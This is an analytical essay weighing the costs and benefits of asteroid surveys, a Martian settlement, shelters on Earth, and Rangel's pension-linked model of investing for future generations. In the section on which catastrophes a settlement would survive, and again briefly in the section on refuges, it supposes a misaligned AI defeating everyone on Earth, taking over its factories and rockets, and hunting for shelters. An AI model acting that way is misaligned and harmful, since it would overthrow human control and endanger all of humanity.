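By the end of 2022, the cost estimate was $1.2 billion and the promised launch date was June 2028. Most of the delay came from a budget choice. NASA had been aiming to launch in 2026, but in its budget request for 2023 it proposed cutting the project's yearly funding from more than $140 million to about $40 million to pay for other missions. The cause of the cost increase is less clear. The first estimate came before engineers had a detailed design, so some increase was likely anyway, but stretching out a project also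 raises its cost because staff must be paid for longer.

Events since then suggest that engineering was not the main obstacle. By May 2025 the telescope was several months ahead of the 2028 commitment. JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026), from the laboratory that manages the mission, gives a launch date of no earlier than September 2027. NASA (2026) announced in October that the spacecraft's sunshade was ready.

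NEO Surveyor's sunshade will let it look closer to the Sun than telescopes on the ground can. The telescope will also detect heat instead of reflected light, which helps it find asteroids as dark as charcoal. *The Sensitivity of NEO Surveyor to Low-Perihelion Asteroids* (2024) uses simulations of asteroids whose orbits take them near the Sun. It estimates that five years of observation would find more than 90 percent of those a few hundred metres wide, but a much smaller share of those around 50 metres wide.

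### The own-interest test

Spaceguard easily passes the own-interest test. Suppose people alive in the 1990s had 40 years left on average, and a warning gave a 50 percent chance of preventing the disaster. With the table's other assumptions, and today's population for simplicity, finding 95 percent of the largest asteroids would save about 26,000 lives on average, at $2,700 each. About 4 percent of those lives would be American, so if the US government counted only its own citizens, the cost would be about $67,000 per life, far below the $7 million or more at which US agencies value a life.

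The conclusion is hard to overturn with less favorable assumptions. Discounting at 7 percent a year raises the cost to about $200,000 per American life saved. If a warning gave only a 5 percent chance of preventing the disaster, the cost would be $2 million per life, which is still worth paying.

The case for NEO Surveyor is less clear, because the mission costs about 17 times as much and the objects it is mainly looking for would kill fewer people. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory, a new telescope in Chile, may also do much of the same work. It is expected to find 72.4 percent of near-Earth objects over 140 metres in its ten-year survey, according to *Predictions of the LSST Solar System Yield* (2025). *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (2026) puts the figure at 79.7 percent for simulated asteroids on course to hit Earth. Only the objects that Rubin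 would miss should count as a benefit of NEO Surveyor.

The low case below assumes that NEO Surveyor raises the share of dangerous asteroids found from 80 to 90 percent, and the high case from 72 to 97 percent. The benefits run for 40 years, roughly how long people alive now have left to live on average. Discounting reduces those 40 years to the equivalent of 13 at a rate of 7 percent and 27 at a rate of 2 percent. People in poorer countries can pay less to reduce their risk of death, so the low case uses a worldwide average of $2 million per life, while the high case applies the lowest American figure to everyone.

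| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Impacts per 100,000 years | 4 | 9 |
| Extra share of objects found | 10 points | 25 points |
| Average deaths per impact | 200,000 | 5 million |
| Chance that a warning prevents the deaths | 50% | 90% |
| **Lives saved per year, on average** | **0.4** | **101** |
| Value of a life | $2 million | $7 million |
| Years of benefit after discounting | 13 | 27 |
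| **Total benefit** | **$10 million** | **$19 billion** |
| Cost | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |

The two answers differ by a factor of more than 1,800, and the cost lies between them, so someone who wanted to could use defensible numbers to conclude either that the spending is worthwhile or that it isn't.

A middle set of assumptions is 6 impacts per 100,000 years, an increase of 18 percentage points in the share of asteroids found, a 70 percent chance that a warning works, a value of $3 million per life and 20 years of benefit. Under these assumptions, the telescope pays for itself if the average impact would kill at least 2.6 million people. The blast alone would kill far fewer, so the result depends on famine after the largest impacts in the class. The telescope breaks even if an impact by an object over 420 metres wide would starve about 20 million people, or one in 400 people worldwide.

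That threshold is probably too low, because larger asteroids are easier to see and fewer of them are missing from the catalogue. If NEO Surveyor adds only half as much for these larger asteroids, the threshold rises to about 40 million. A famine on that scale is plausible, given the loss of plant growth that Dai and Timmermann simulated for a Bennu-sized asteroid, but not inevitable, since food stocks and trade could keep many people alive.

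The calculation also leaves out destroyed property, smaller asteroids and the telescope's scientific discoveries, all of which favour building it. On balance, NEO Surveyor probably passes the own-interest test for the world as a whole, but by a much smaller margin than Spaceguard.

The case for the telescope is weaker for the United States alone, because American taxpayers cover nearly the whole cost and receive about 4 percent of the protection. Even at $11.8 million per American life, the Department of Transportation's main figure, the telescope is worth its cost under the middle values only if impacts kill an average of about 17 million people each, which would mean a famine that killed roughly 130 million. A government that counted only its own citizens could reasonably hesitate over a telescope that humanity should buy. The difference between the national and global results is a free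 rider problem among countries, and it would exist even if nobody cared about future generations.

### Adding later generations

A little altruism could close that gap, because the full $1.2 billion comes to a one-time payment of $3.64 per American. If people would willingly pay that much to protect later generations, the telescope passes the interest-plus-altruism test regardless of how much it benefits people alive today. Polls on asteroid monitoring offer some evidence of whether they would.

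The all-generations test appears to strengthen the case for the telescope even more, assuming that nobody would build one later if NASA didn't build one now. A century of benefits with no discount is worth five times as much as the 20 years in the middle case, and the number of deaths needed to break even falls from 2.6 million per impact to about 530,000. But if the next generation would launch one in 20 years, launching now adds only 20 years of protection, and most of the people who benefit are already alive.

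A later generation can fill in a missing asteroid catalogue at any time before an impact, probably with better telescopes, whereas it can't undo the loss of a species or a stable climate. Delaying the search does real harm only if an asteroid arrives in the meantime or is found too late to deflect.

Extinction would be the exception, because no later generation could make up for it. But asteroid searches have already provided most of the protection they can offer against it. The chance that an object over a kilometre wide would strike in any given century was about 1 in 6,000. About 5 percent of these objects are still unfound, and the chance that one of them will strike in the next hundred years is about 1 in 110,000. Even if NEO Surveyor found them all, it would remove only about an eighteenth as much of this risk as Spaceguard did, at 17 times the cost, and so provide roughly 1/300 as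 much protection against extinction per dollar.

If only 88 percent have been found, as the lower estimate has it, the remaining risk would more than double, but the comparison wouldn't change much. Comets are a better reason for caution. Nugent and colleagues point out that astronomers know much less about long-period comets, which can strike three times as fast as a typical asteroid, and so with nine times the energy for the same mass. Many spend centuries far from the Sun, where surveys can't catalogue them, so some danger from large impacts will remain even when the asteroid catalogue is complete.

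So the case for the remaining search rests mainly on its benefits to people alive now and those born in the next few decades. Protecting humanity's whole future was a much better argument for Spaceguard than it is for NEO Surveyor.

### Whether ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough

Shulman and Thornley apply a broader version of this argument to preventing nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They argue that a package of measures costing less than $400 billion would be worth the money for Americans already alive, without counting any benefit to future generations.

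They begin with estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) is about existential risk. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10 percent from AI and 3 percent from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 percent. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17 percent

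Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85 percent per decade. A catastrophe on this scale would kill more than half of humanity, so the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one during the next ten years. That is roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Under less cautious assumptions, with the package reducing the risk by 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.1, each life valued at $11.8 million, and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefit would be about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. Shulman and Thornley also consider a package that costs $1 trillion and reduces the risk by only 0.1 percentage points. Under their cautious assumptions, the United States should not buy it alone, but a group of countries that shared the cost should. Much the same is true of NEO Surveyor.

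These risk figures are judgements, whereas astronomers can count asteroids and calculate their orbits. This may not matter, because the gap between the two risks is so large. A 17 percent chance per century is about 1,000 times the chance of a kilometre-sized asteroid striking, as estimated before anyone had searched for them. Even if Ord's estimates were 100 times too high, the three dangers together would still be ten times as likely as such a strike. A government could therefore find that an asteroid telescope is worth its cost, but that the same money would save more lives if spent on a pandemic laboratory.

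Shulman and Thornley conclude that people who care about the distant future should ask governments to follow ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They argue that this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a policy centred on future generations, and that voters could accept it. In their view, the usual argument from the huge number of possible future people would justify doing more than voters would accept.

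Ord disagrees that concern for the future has to demand too much of people today. Most people believe that everyone alive matters equally, wherever they live, but don't conclude that a government may demand unlimited sacrifices from its citizens to help foreigners. The same limits can apply to sacrifices for future generations. Ord adds that many people would find extinction especially bad for reasons that don't involve counting future lives, such as a duty not to break a chain of generations stretching back into prehistory. His own proposals are modest. He estimates that the world spends less than a thousandth of a percent of its income on existential risks and suggests spending at least 100 times more, with 1 percent of income as a possible long-term goal.

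Thornley replied that the criticism applied only to the argument from the number of future lives, and that other arguments give a finance ministry too little guidance. A duty to keep the chain unbroken doesn't determine how much risk a billion dollars must remove to be worth spending. Thornley seems right about budgeting. Ord's limits show that a person can value the future without becoming a fanatic, but a government would still need something like cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend.

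### Why Spaceguard's long-run benefits were predictable

Longtermism is roughly the view that, in a large class of decisions, the best option is the one that is best for the distant future. Thorstad doubts that the class is so large, but accepts that the view may well have been correct about Spaceguard. He is interested in decisions where one option's expected long-run benefits are larger than the short-run effects of every alternative.

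To show that Spaceguard qualifies, Thorstad assumes that an undetected kilometre-sized asteroid would have only a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction if it struck, and that 10¹³ people are still to come, the lowest estimate he considers. He puts the survey's cost at about $7 per future life, against several thousand dollars for the best charities working today. The $7 seems to leave out the 1-in-6,000 chance that such an asteroid strikes in a given century. With that included, his assumptions give about $42,000:

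$70 million ÷ (10¹³ × 1/6,000 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ $42,000

His conclusion can still hold after the correction, but it requires assuming a larger future population. With Barrett and Schmidt's figure of 10¹⁴ future people, the cost is about $4,200 per future life, roughly the same as for the best charities. With 10¹⁶, it is $42. The earlier estimate of $2,700 for each life saved among people already living suggests that Congress did not need to settle the question.

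Thorstad names three factors that usually keep long-run benefits from dominating a decision. The first, which he calls rapid diminution, is that large effects on the distant future are often so improbable that they add little to the expected value. The effects of even enormous shocks tend to fade. Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s, and half a century after American bombing in Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant differences in population or poverty between the areas hit hardest and least.

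Another factor is washing out, where possible good and bad effects cancel because nobody can predict which will occur. A driver might crash into the future founder of a world government or that person's chief opponent. Historians still can't tell whether the Roman destruction of Carthage made the present better or worse. The remaining factor is option unawareness, which means that nobody may have thought of the actions that would most help the distant future.

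Thorstad argues that Spaceguard largely escapes all three. The effects of extinction don't fade with time, the laws of motion let astronomers predict an asteroid's path for decades or centuries, and a telescope is a familiar tool with an obvious use. The claim that Spaceguard escapes washing out is the least secure, because a spacecraft that can push an asteroid away from Earth could in principle push one towards it. Ord has raised this danger, and anyone who thinks such misuse is more likely than a natural impact could reject the whole programme.

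The long-term case for searching for smaller asteroids is weaker. Their impacts can be predicted just as well as those of larger asteroids, but a region devastated by a 140-metre asteroid would probably recover, as Hiroshima did, and the effects might be hard to find a century later.

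## Testing a harder case: a self-sustaining settlement beyond Earth

An asteroid survey guards against one well-understood danger. Supporters of a self-sustaining settlement hope it would guard against almost every danger, including some nobody has thought of. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company's draft prospectus for its stock market listing, calls this "species-level redundancy". Shanon FitzGerald made a similar case on the economics site Econlib in 2021, comparing humanity to a friend who keeps all their money in one place.

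A settlement beyond Earth works as insurance only if it can survive catastrophes on Earth, just as spreading money across investments helps only if they don't all lose their value together. Most of the dispute is about how often a catastrophe on Earth would destroy the settlement too.

### Gottlieb's three premises

Gottlieb presents the case for settlement as an argument about "pockets" of humanity. Two pockets are independent if a catastrophe in one does not necessarily cause one in the other.

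1. A catastrophe can cause extinction or the collapse of civilisation only if it reaches every pocket.
2. Making the pockets independent greatly lowers the chance that a catastrophe reaches all of them.
3. Settling space would make the pockets independent.

If all three are true, settling space would greatly lower the chance of a catastrophe that reaches everyone.

Premise 1 is close to true by definition, at least for extinction. The problem is how Gottlieb defines "independent". Earth and Mars would count as independent even if a catastrophe on Earth destroyed the Martian settlement 99 times out of 100, since it would not *necessarily* do so. That makes premise 3 easy to accept, but premise 2 no longer follows. A stricter definition would support premise 2 but make premise 3 much harder to defend.

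It is clearer to ask for a probability:

P(everyone is lost) = P(Earth is lost) × P(the settlement is lost, given that Earth is)

Suppose the chance of losing Earth is 1 percent per century. If the settlement would also be lost in half of those cases, the chance of losing everyone falls to 0.5 percent per century. If it would be lost in all of them, it adds no protection, however far away it is.

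### Which catastrophes a settlement would survive

An asteroid that hit Earth would leave Mars untouched, so the two planets face this risk almost independently. But a settlement on Mars would remove little risk, because astronomers have already found most of the largest asteroids and most impacts would leave many survivors on Earth.

Nuclear war is a weaker reason to settle Mars than it seems. The blasts and fallout would not reach Mars, but Earth after a nuclear war would still have breathable air, liquid water, soil and normal gravity. People with the technology to sustain a city on Mars could probably sustain one in New Zealand. A settlement would prevent human extinction only if the war killed everyone on Earth, including people on remote islands, and spared the settlers, who might belong to one of the countries fighting. The same is largely true of climate change, since even very severe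 warming would leave Earth easier to live on than Mars.

Engineered pandemics are probably the best argument for a settlement. The journey to Mars takes months, long enough for most infections to show themselves before a ship lands. But a settlement with its own laboratories would also be a second place where a pandemic could start. Call the chance that Earth produces a deadly enough disease *g*, and suppose the settlement produces them at a fraction *f* of Earth's rate. If each outbreak has a chance *s* of reaching the other world, the chance of losing everyone is about:

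(1 + f) × g × s

Without the settlement, it would be *g*, so the settlement helps as long as *s* is below 1 ÷ (1 + f). That limit would be 50 percent if the settlers did as much dangerous biology as everyone on Earth, and 91 percent if they did a tenth as much. Months of quarantine should keep *s* well below either figure, unless someone spreads the disease on purpose.

A settlement would protect humanity least against misaligned AI, an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, and settlers would rely on computers for the air they breathe. An AI system that had defeated everyone on Earth could also use Earth's factories and rockets. Gottlieb accepts that this risk may be strongly correlated between worlds, but replies that a settlement would still remove the uncorrelated part of the total risk, even if it could not make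 humanity safe by itself.

That reply is correct, but it leaves open how large the uncorrelated part is. Ord put the risk from AI at 10 percent and the risk from engineered pandemics at 3 percent, so a settlement would help less against the larger risk. Suppose a settlement would be lost in 95 percent of AI catastrophes and 40 percent of pandemics. It would then remove 0.5 percentage points of the AI risk and 1.8 points of the pandemic risk, or 2.3 of the combined 13 points.

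A cut of 2.3 points would still be a large benefit, several times what Shulman and Thornley expect from their whole package of measures over a decade. But Ord's figures cover the next hundred years, and the settlement would probably not be ready within that time.

### Why it would take a century or more

A settlement that could only just feed itself would be little better than a base that needs supply ships, because one bad accident could destroy it. Gottlieb cites an estimate that 110 people could be enough to survive on another planet, but infertility, inbreeding or the loss of a few key machines could wipe out a group that small. He therefore sets the target at one million people, about the size of a moderately large city, because a settlement that large could take heavy losses and still keep its industries running.

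The figure of one million people is a judgement rather than a calculation. Gottlieb considers the objection that half as many might be enough, and replies that this may not save much time because the early infrastructure could take far longer to build than the second half-million people would take to arrive. That seems plausible for a target of 500,000. It would be less convincing if 20,000 people with good machines were enough, and advances in robotics could reduce the number needed.

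Gottlieb estimates how long a settlement of a million people would take by looking only at food. Kevin Cannon and Daniel Britt of the University of Central Florida modelled population growth, calorie needs, land use and possible food sources for a Martian settlement of that size. The settlers would eat plants, insects and meat grown from cells. They would farm mostly underground, because greenhouses strong enough for the thin, cold Martian air would block too much of the weak sunlight. Gottlieb says the farms would need 9,000 miles of tunnels, each twelve feet wide, lit by LEDs and by sunlight collected at the surface. That is about 53 square metres of floor per settler, and finishing the tunnels in a century would mean building 145 kilometres a year.

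Accounts of what the study found differ. Mary Ann Liebert (2019), whose journal published the study, announced that Mars could become self-sufficient in food "within 100 years", while Gottlieb treats a hundred years as a lower bound. The difference matters less than it seems to, because the model counts from the start of settlement, and a settlement would also have to make its own medicines, computer chips, spare parts and the machines that produce them. A century looks optimistic for the whole project, although much better automation could shorten the time needed.

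### Launch costs and plans in 2026

Getting to orbit has become far cheaper. SpaceX cites NASA figures of about $2,700 per kilogram for its Falcon 9 rocket, against a historical average of $18,500. The company wants Starship, its much larger rocket, to cut that average by at least 99 percent, to $185 or less. Gottlieb mentions an eventual aim of $10 per kilogram.

The table shows what a million tonnes of cargo would cost at these prices. A million tonnes is one tonne per settler, which is very little for someone who has to live on Mars.

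| Price per kilogram to orbit | Cost of launching a million tonnes |
|---|---|
| $18,500 (historical average) | $18.5 trillion |
| $2,700 (Falcon 9) | $2.7 trillion |
| $185 (Starship's target) | $185 billion |
| $10 (eventual aim) | $10 billion |

These figures cover only the trip to Earth orbit. A ship bound for Mars has to refuel in orbit, using fuel launched by other rockets. If each tonne of cargo needs ten tonnes of fuel, the cost at Starship's target price rises to about $2 trillion, excluding any construction on Mars.

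Nobody has shown that Starship can reach its target. The trade site New Space Economy notes that Musk's figures are for SpaceX's own costs, which may differ from customer prices, and that they remain unproven until the company reuses the whole rocket and flies it often. Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026. It released a batch of internet satellites, and SpaceX then cut the flight short for safety, according to AP's *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026). In October, Jones's *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (2026) reported that Starship still had to demonstrate major capabilities before it could fly full missions to the Moon and Mars. SpaceX itself put Starship delays at the top of its list of risks to investors, according to Satellite Today's *SpaceX’s IPO Filing Gives First Look Into Company’s Financials* (2026).

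The scale is also unprecedented. SpaceX had launched about 7,400 tonnes in total by March 2026. A million tonnes is about 135 times as much and would take 10,000 Starship flights at the planned 100 tonnes each.

Musk now wants to build a city on the Moon first, within about ten years, because it would be faster, and to start sending material to Mars within seven, according to the New York Post story *Elon Musk’s plans to colonize space launches this year* (Zimmerman, 2026). *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna* (Folk, 2026) reports that he hopes to take up to tens of thousands of people to a lunar base in that time. Musk admitted that the number was outlandish, given that only about a dozen people have ever been there. NASA's schedule is slower. Four astronauts flew around the Moon in April 2026, and next year's mission will practise docking in Earth orbit, according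 to PBS's *SpaceX launches its biggest Starship mega rocket yet on test flight*.

A Moon city would be a weaker backup than a Martian one. The Moon is only about three days away, so an infected traveller could arrive before feeling ill, and the city would depend on supplies from Earth for a long time. SpaceX describes the Moon as a stepping stone to Mars. A lunar city could make a Martian settlement cheaper if that is right, but it could also divert money and attention from Mars for decades.

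### Refuges on Earth

If the aim is to make sure that somebody survives, shelters on Earth are a cheaper option than shelters in space. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra compared the two in a 2015 paper on isolated refuges. Gottlieb reports that cost was the main advantage of shelters on Earth, and quotes their conclusion that if minimising the risk of global catastrophe is the only goal, "extraterrestrial refuges are unlikely to be advantageous".

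Gottlieb replies that a refuge underground or in the ocean would not protect against some threats, such as a massive asteroid impact, and he doubts that it would protect against any threat better than a settlement in space would. He also points out that the price of settlement depends on technology, as Baum and his colleagues accept, and that launch costs have been falling.

Even if he is right that a settlement would protect at least as well against every threat, a government with a limited budget would still have to ask how much protection it gets for each dollar. Putting one tonne per settler into orbit would cost $185 billion, at a launch price that Starship has yet to reach. The same money would pay for Shulman and Thornley's refuges for 112 years, at $5 a year per American.

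Refuges would also be ready sooner. Suppose they could open in 10 years and protect half as well as a settlement that took 150 years to finish. The settlement would not catch up in total protection until about 290 years from now. If the coming century is especially dangerous, as Ord believes, catching up would take even longer.

The case for a settlement is stronger over very long periods. Survivors in a shelter eventually have to come out, so a shelter is little use if the surface stays deadly for centuries. A hostile government or AI system could also search Earth for shelters more easily than it could attack another planet. But these advantages apply to a fairly narrow set of disasters, and a government could buy shelters now and still build a settlement later.

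### Sound waiting and buck-passing

A reader of FitzGerald's article, Christophe Biocca, replied on Econlib that the same argument had made as much sense in the 1980s. He thought acting on it then would probably have produced a very expensive Mars presence that nobody could sustain. In his view, the cheaper rockets that now make settlement thinkable came mainly from companies looking for better ways to launch commercial satellites.

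SpaceX's accounts partly support this. In 2025 its internet and phone business made an operating profit of $4.4 billion, while the company spent $3 billion developing Starship. Taxpayers have helped too. PBS reports that NASA is paying SpaceX and its rival Blue Origin billions of dollars for lunar landers. But launch prices came down without satellite customers or NASA having to pay for a city on Mars.

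Every generation can say that waiting would be cheaper. Gottlieb expects people alive now to prefer that the next generation take on the project, and that generation to have the same reason to leave it to the one after. A country that is waiting sensibly looks the same from outside as one that is leaving its responsibility to later generations, because neither is building anything.

One way to tell sound planning from buck-passing is to imagine a single generation that lives through the whole period, pays every bill and faces every danger. If that generation would choose to wait, the delay is sound planning. If it would start now, the delay is buck-passing, because it benefits people today only by leaving someone else to pay or take the risk.

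Such a generation would not start launching a city at today's prices. Sending the million tonnes on Falcon 9 would cost $2.5 trillion more than sending them at Starship's target price. About a sixth of that saving could pay for Shulman and Thornley's whole package, which would also make the generation safer this century. Starting later might not delay completion much, because better machines could dig the tunnels faster.

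But it would not spend the savings on a tax cut and ignore the danger. A cheaper settlement in 2150 would not compensate people who never exist because of a disaster in 2120. Waiting is easiest to defend when the money saved goes into another protection that works sooner.

The same imaginary generation would also start early on any slow work that nobody else will pay for. Satellite companies have a reason to make rockets cheaper, but not to find out whether children can grow up healthy in Mars's gravity, which is a little over a third of Earth's, or whether a sealed farm can run for twenty years without failing. Experiments like these take decades regardless of funding, so putting them off could delay everything that depends on them.

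A government could show that it is serious by naming its conditions in advance. It might promise to begin building once launch prices fall below $200 per kilogram and a sealed farm has fed a thousand people for ten years. If both conditions were met and the government then lowered the price threshold to $50, people would have good reason to suspect it of leaving the work to later generations.

### Whether settlement could make things worse

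The worst outcome considered so far is wasted money, but some critics think settling space could increase the danger to humanity. The political scientist Daniel Deudney examines the risks at length in *Dark Skies* (2020). In a passage Gottlieb quotes, the philosopher Torres argues that a settled universe would be "poised and spring-loaded for violence".

Torres argues that people who spread through space would gradually diverge in biology, language, emotions and moral beliefs. Some societies would almost certainly be inclined to violence, which would give their neighbours a reason to strike first. Because of their differences, even peaceful societies would struggle to trust one another, so they might arm themselves too. On Earth, a government can keep the peace between people who don't trust each other, but it could not easily police societies separated by the vast distances of space.

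The argument works best for many civilisations around distant stars, and less well for a settlement on Mars. Earth and Mars could exchange messages in under an hour, and a young settlement would have strong reasons to avoid fighting the planet that supplied it. A million settlers would also be heavily outnumbered by the billions of people on Earth. People on Mars would take a very long time to become a different species, and they might have little to fight Earth over.

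A settlement works as a backup only if it can survive without Earth, but that independence would also remove one of the main restraints on war between the two worlds, because the settlement would no longer need peace to feed itself. The settlement might also be able to push an asteroid towards Earth. It is hard to say how much this matters, since nobody has any experience of relations between planets.

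Gottlieb supports settlement but worries that settling space in a hurry could create suffering risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. If astronomers found that an asteroid would destroy all life on Earth in three years, people would stop neglecting settlement because they would be saving themselves and not distant descendants. But they would also make mistakes that they might never be able to correct.

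His own timetable makes this example less worrying. If a self-sustaining settlement takes at least a century, a three-year rush would most likely end in the settlers' deaths. That would be terrible, but suffering on an astronomical scale would require the settlement to survive, go badly and grow. A fifty-year rush seems more dangerous, because it might produce a society that could survive with its early mistakes built in.

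Gottlieb also worries about who is likely to plan so far ahead. A totalitarian party determined to rule forever might care deeply about the distant future and could force its people to build a settlement. Life in space already limits freedom, because settlers cannot escape whoever controls the air supply. Under such a party, the settlement could become a prison that lasts for centuries and spreads to other worlds.

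One reply is that dictators often plan for their own survival rather than the distant future, so such a regime may be rare. Another is that it could do just as much harm on Earth, where it would have billions of subjects. Neither reply removes the worry, because a settlement could give the regime somewhere to survive a defeat on Earth. Gottlieb sees this danger as a reason to reform democracies so that they plan further ahead, not as a reason to avoid settling space.

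### The three tests

More public spending on a settlement fails the own-interest test. A child born in 2026 would turn 100 at about the time the first Martian city might feed itself, so almost nobody alive today would be safer because of it. They could benefit from cheaper launches, new science and the excitement of a landing, but rockets and small outposts would provide those without a city of a million people. The result would change only if a settlement became self-sustaining within a few decades, which would be much faster than Cannon and Britt's model suggests. (Private investors who want to risk their own money are a different matter, since the test concerns whether taxpayers should add more.)

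The interest-plus-altruism test depends on what people would pay to protect later generations. Spread over a century, the $2 trillion for launching cargo and fuel comes to about $62 a year for each American, compared with $5 in the refuge example. Construction would add to that, and nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. Other countries could share the cost. But people who only want to protect their descendants could do so sooner and more cheaply with refuges, so a settlement should probably come later. The case for a settlement is stronger if many people think spreading to other worlds is worthwhile in itself.

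On the all-generations test, the result depends heavily on how much the settlement reduces the risk of extinction. Suppose it costs $10 trillion in total and there will be 10¹⁴ future people. If it cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, it costs $100 per future life saved in expectation, far less than the several thousand dollars that the best charities need to save a life today. If it cuts the risk by only 0.002 points, the cost rises to $5,000 per life, about the same as for the charities.

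But if settlement instead raised the risk by 0.002 points, through war or a disease from a Martian laboratory, the expected loss would be two billion lives, in addition to the $10 trillion spent. Nobody can estimate an interplanetary society's effect on this risk to within a few thousandths of a percentage point. So supporters and critics can agree that the future matters enormously and still disagree about whether a settlement would be one of the best things humanity could do or one of the worst. The benefit is also smaller for anyone who denies that people lose out by never existing.

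Even someone optimistic about all of this need not conclude that governments should start building now. On present figures, refuges and pandemic prevention look like better ways to spend the next hundred billion dollars, and launch prices may keep falling in the meantime. There is a stronger case that research on sealed farms and on health in low gravity is underfunded, at least on the all-generations test. A programme costing $100 million a year for thirty years would total $3 billion, less than a thousandth of the settlement cost assumed above, and would show whether people can live on Mars before anyone committed to sending a million of them. Critics who expect settlement to do harm would still object, since success would make settlement more likely.

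## Finding the cause in theory: why each generation leaves the cost to the next

Thirty years of research on sealed farms and low gravity would cost very little compared with a settlement, but the taxpayers who paid for it would never live in one. Rangel asked when people would pay for such projects if they cared only about themselves. Most people are not that selfish, but the assumption helps separate investment that self-interest can support from investment that needs altruism.

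### A model with three stages of life

In Rangel's model, everyone lives through youth, middle age and old age, with one generation at each stage at any time. The middle-aged generation makes the decisions and pays for them. It can spend on a forward good, an investment that benefits only later generations. It can also spend on a backward good, a transfer from working people to the old, such as a state pension.

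If the forward good is the only thing to decide, a selfish generation invests nothing. It keeps whatever earlier generations invested no matter what it does, and it gains nothing from what its successors invest, because those benefits go to people who come later still. Its successors therefore cannot use the forward good to reward it for investing or punish it for refusing. If they retaliated by refusing to invest too, they would hurt only the people after them. Every generation faces the same choice, so investment stays at zero forever, even if each dollar would bring later people a thousand.

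Pensions work differently because old people depend on what the next generation decides. If voters pay pensions only to people who supported their own parents, even a selfish middle-aged generation has a reason to support its parents, because otherwise it would get no pension in old age.

### How pensions can support other investments

Rangel's main idea is that the threat of losing a pension can support both pensions and forward investment. Suppose voters pay a pension only to a generation that both supported its parents and made the forward investment. A middle-aged generation that skips the investment saves some money but loses its pension.

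The threat to withhold pensions is believable because the next generation loses nothing by carrying it out. Voters who withhold a pension keep the money, and they still qualify for their own pensions as long as they make the forward investment. The punishment falls only on the generation that broke the rule and lasts one period, after which pensions resume.

A steady level of pensions and forward investment can last if every generation does at least as well by following the rule as by ignoring it:

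V(w − b − f) + B(b) ≥ V(w) + B(0)

Here w is a generation's lifetime wealth, b is what it pays towards its parents' pensions, and f is its forward investment. V is the wellbeing it gets from the money it has left, and B is the wellbeing from its own pension. The left side describes a generation that pays for both goods and later collects a pension of the same size, while the right side describes one that pays for neither and collects nothing.

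In a simplified example of this condition, a generation has 100, pays 20 in pensions, and later receives a pension of 20 that it values at 30. If it also makes a forward investment of f, it ends up with 100 − 20 − f + 30, or 110 − f. If it pays for neither, it keeps 100. It will therefore accept a forward investment of up to 10.

| What the generation pays for | Money left | Value of its own pension | Total |
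|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Pensions only | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Pensions and an investment of 6 | 74 | 30 | 104 |
| Pensions and an investment of 12 | 68 | 30 | 98 |

The example depends on old people valuing a pension of 20 at more than 20. They might do so because they face risks they cannot insure against privately, such as a stock market collapse that wipes out their savings. If they valued the pension at exactly what it cost, there would be no surplus, and selfish voters would invest nothing.

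Pensions are not the only possible link. People saving for retirement also need later governments to honour the national debt and not to confiscate their savings through taxes. Voters could make any of these depend on earlier investment, and each one that produced a surplus would raise the amount a selfish generation was willing to invest. (In 2005 Rangel explored a different route, through the choice of what governments tax.)

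### Why better projects need not get more money

The condition does not include the benefit to later generations. The generation in the example cannot afford a project that costs 12 and brings later people 1,200, but it can afford one that costs 8, whether that project brings them 9 or only 2. The link could therefore also support wasteful projects. It makes no difference whether the benefits arrive in 30 years or 300, or how certain they are.

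This is a limit on how much selfish voters will pay in total. They might well choose the best projects they could afford within it. But proof that a telescope would save twice as many lives in 2182 would not raise the limit.

A generation will pay more for a project if it receives some of the benefits itself. If it is willing to bear a cost of 10, it will also accept a project that costs 14 and returns 4 to it, because the net cost is still 10. Rangel therefore expects voters to support clean air laws, which help people quickly, more readily than measures against global warming, even if the global warming measures would do more good in the long run. By the same reasoning, a selfish electorate might pay for a telescope that finds asteroids threatening its own cities but refuse to pay for a laboratory whose results matter only to settlers in 2150.

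### What changes when people vote

Rangel also built a version with majority voting, because real generations do not decide as one person. In this version, people live for nine decades, two as children, five as workers and two as pensioners. Workers pay for pensions through a payroll tax, and all adults share the cost of the forward good.

The table applies this version to a tax of 10 per decade, which pays for a pension of 25 because there are five workers for every two pensioners. It assumes a real interest rate of 3 percent a year. The second column gives the value of a person's remaining pension payments minus their remaining payroll taxes. It leaves out taxes already paid, so the scheme looks better as people get older.

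| Age | Value of keeping pensions | Vote on pensions | Vote on a forward investment that costs each adult 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20s | −20 | No | No |
| 30s | −14 | No | No |
| 40s | −5 | No | No |
| 50s | +7 | Yes | Yes |
| 60s | +22 | Yes | Yes |
| 70s | +44 | Yes | Yes |
| 80s | +25 | Yes | No |

Four of the seven age groups vote for pensions, but only three vote for the forward investment. People in their 80s vote against the investment because they will die before anyone can punish them for doing so.

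Now suppose that people over 50 are twice as likely to vote as younger adults. Those in their 50s, 60s and 70s then cast 6 of every 11 votes, and the investment passes. An ageing electorate could therefore be good for future generations, contrary to the usual fear. This result depends on the link, because without it selfish voters of any age have no reason to pay for the investment. Rangel cites calculations by the economist Henning Bohn which suggest that American pensions produce the necessary surplus, because they are worth keeping for voters at or above the median age.

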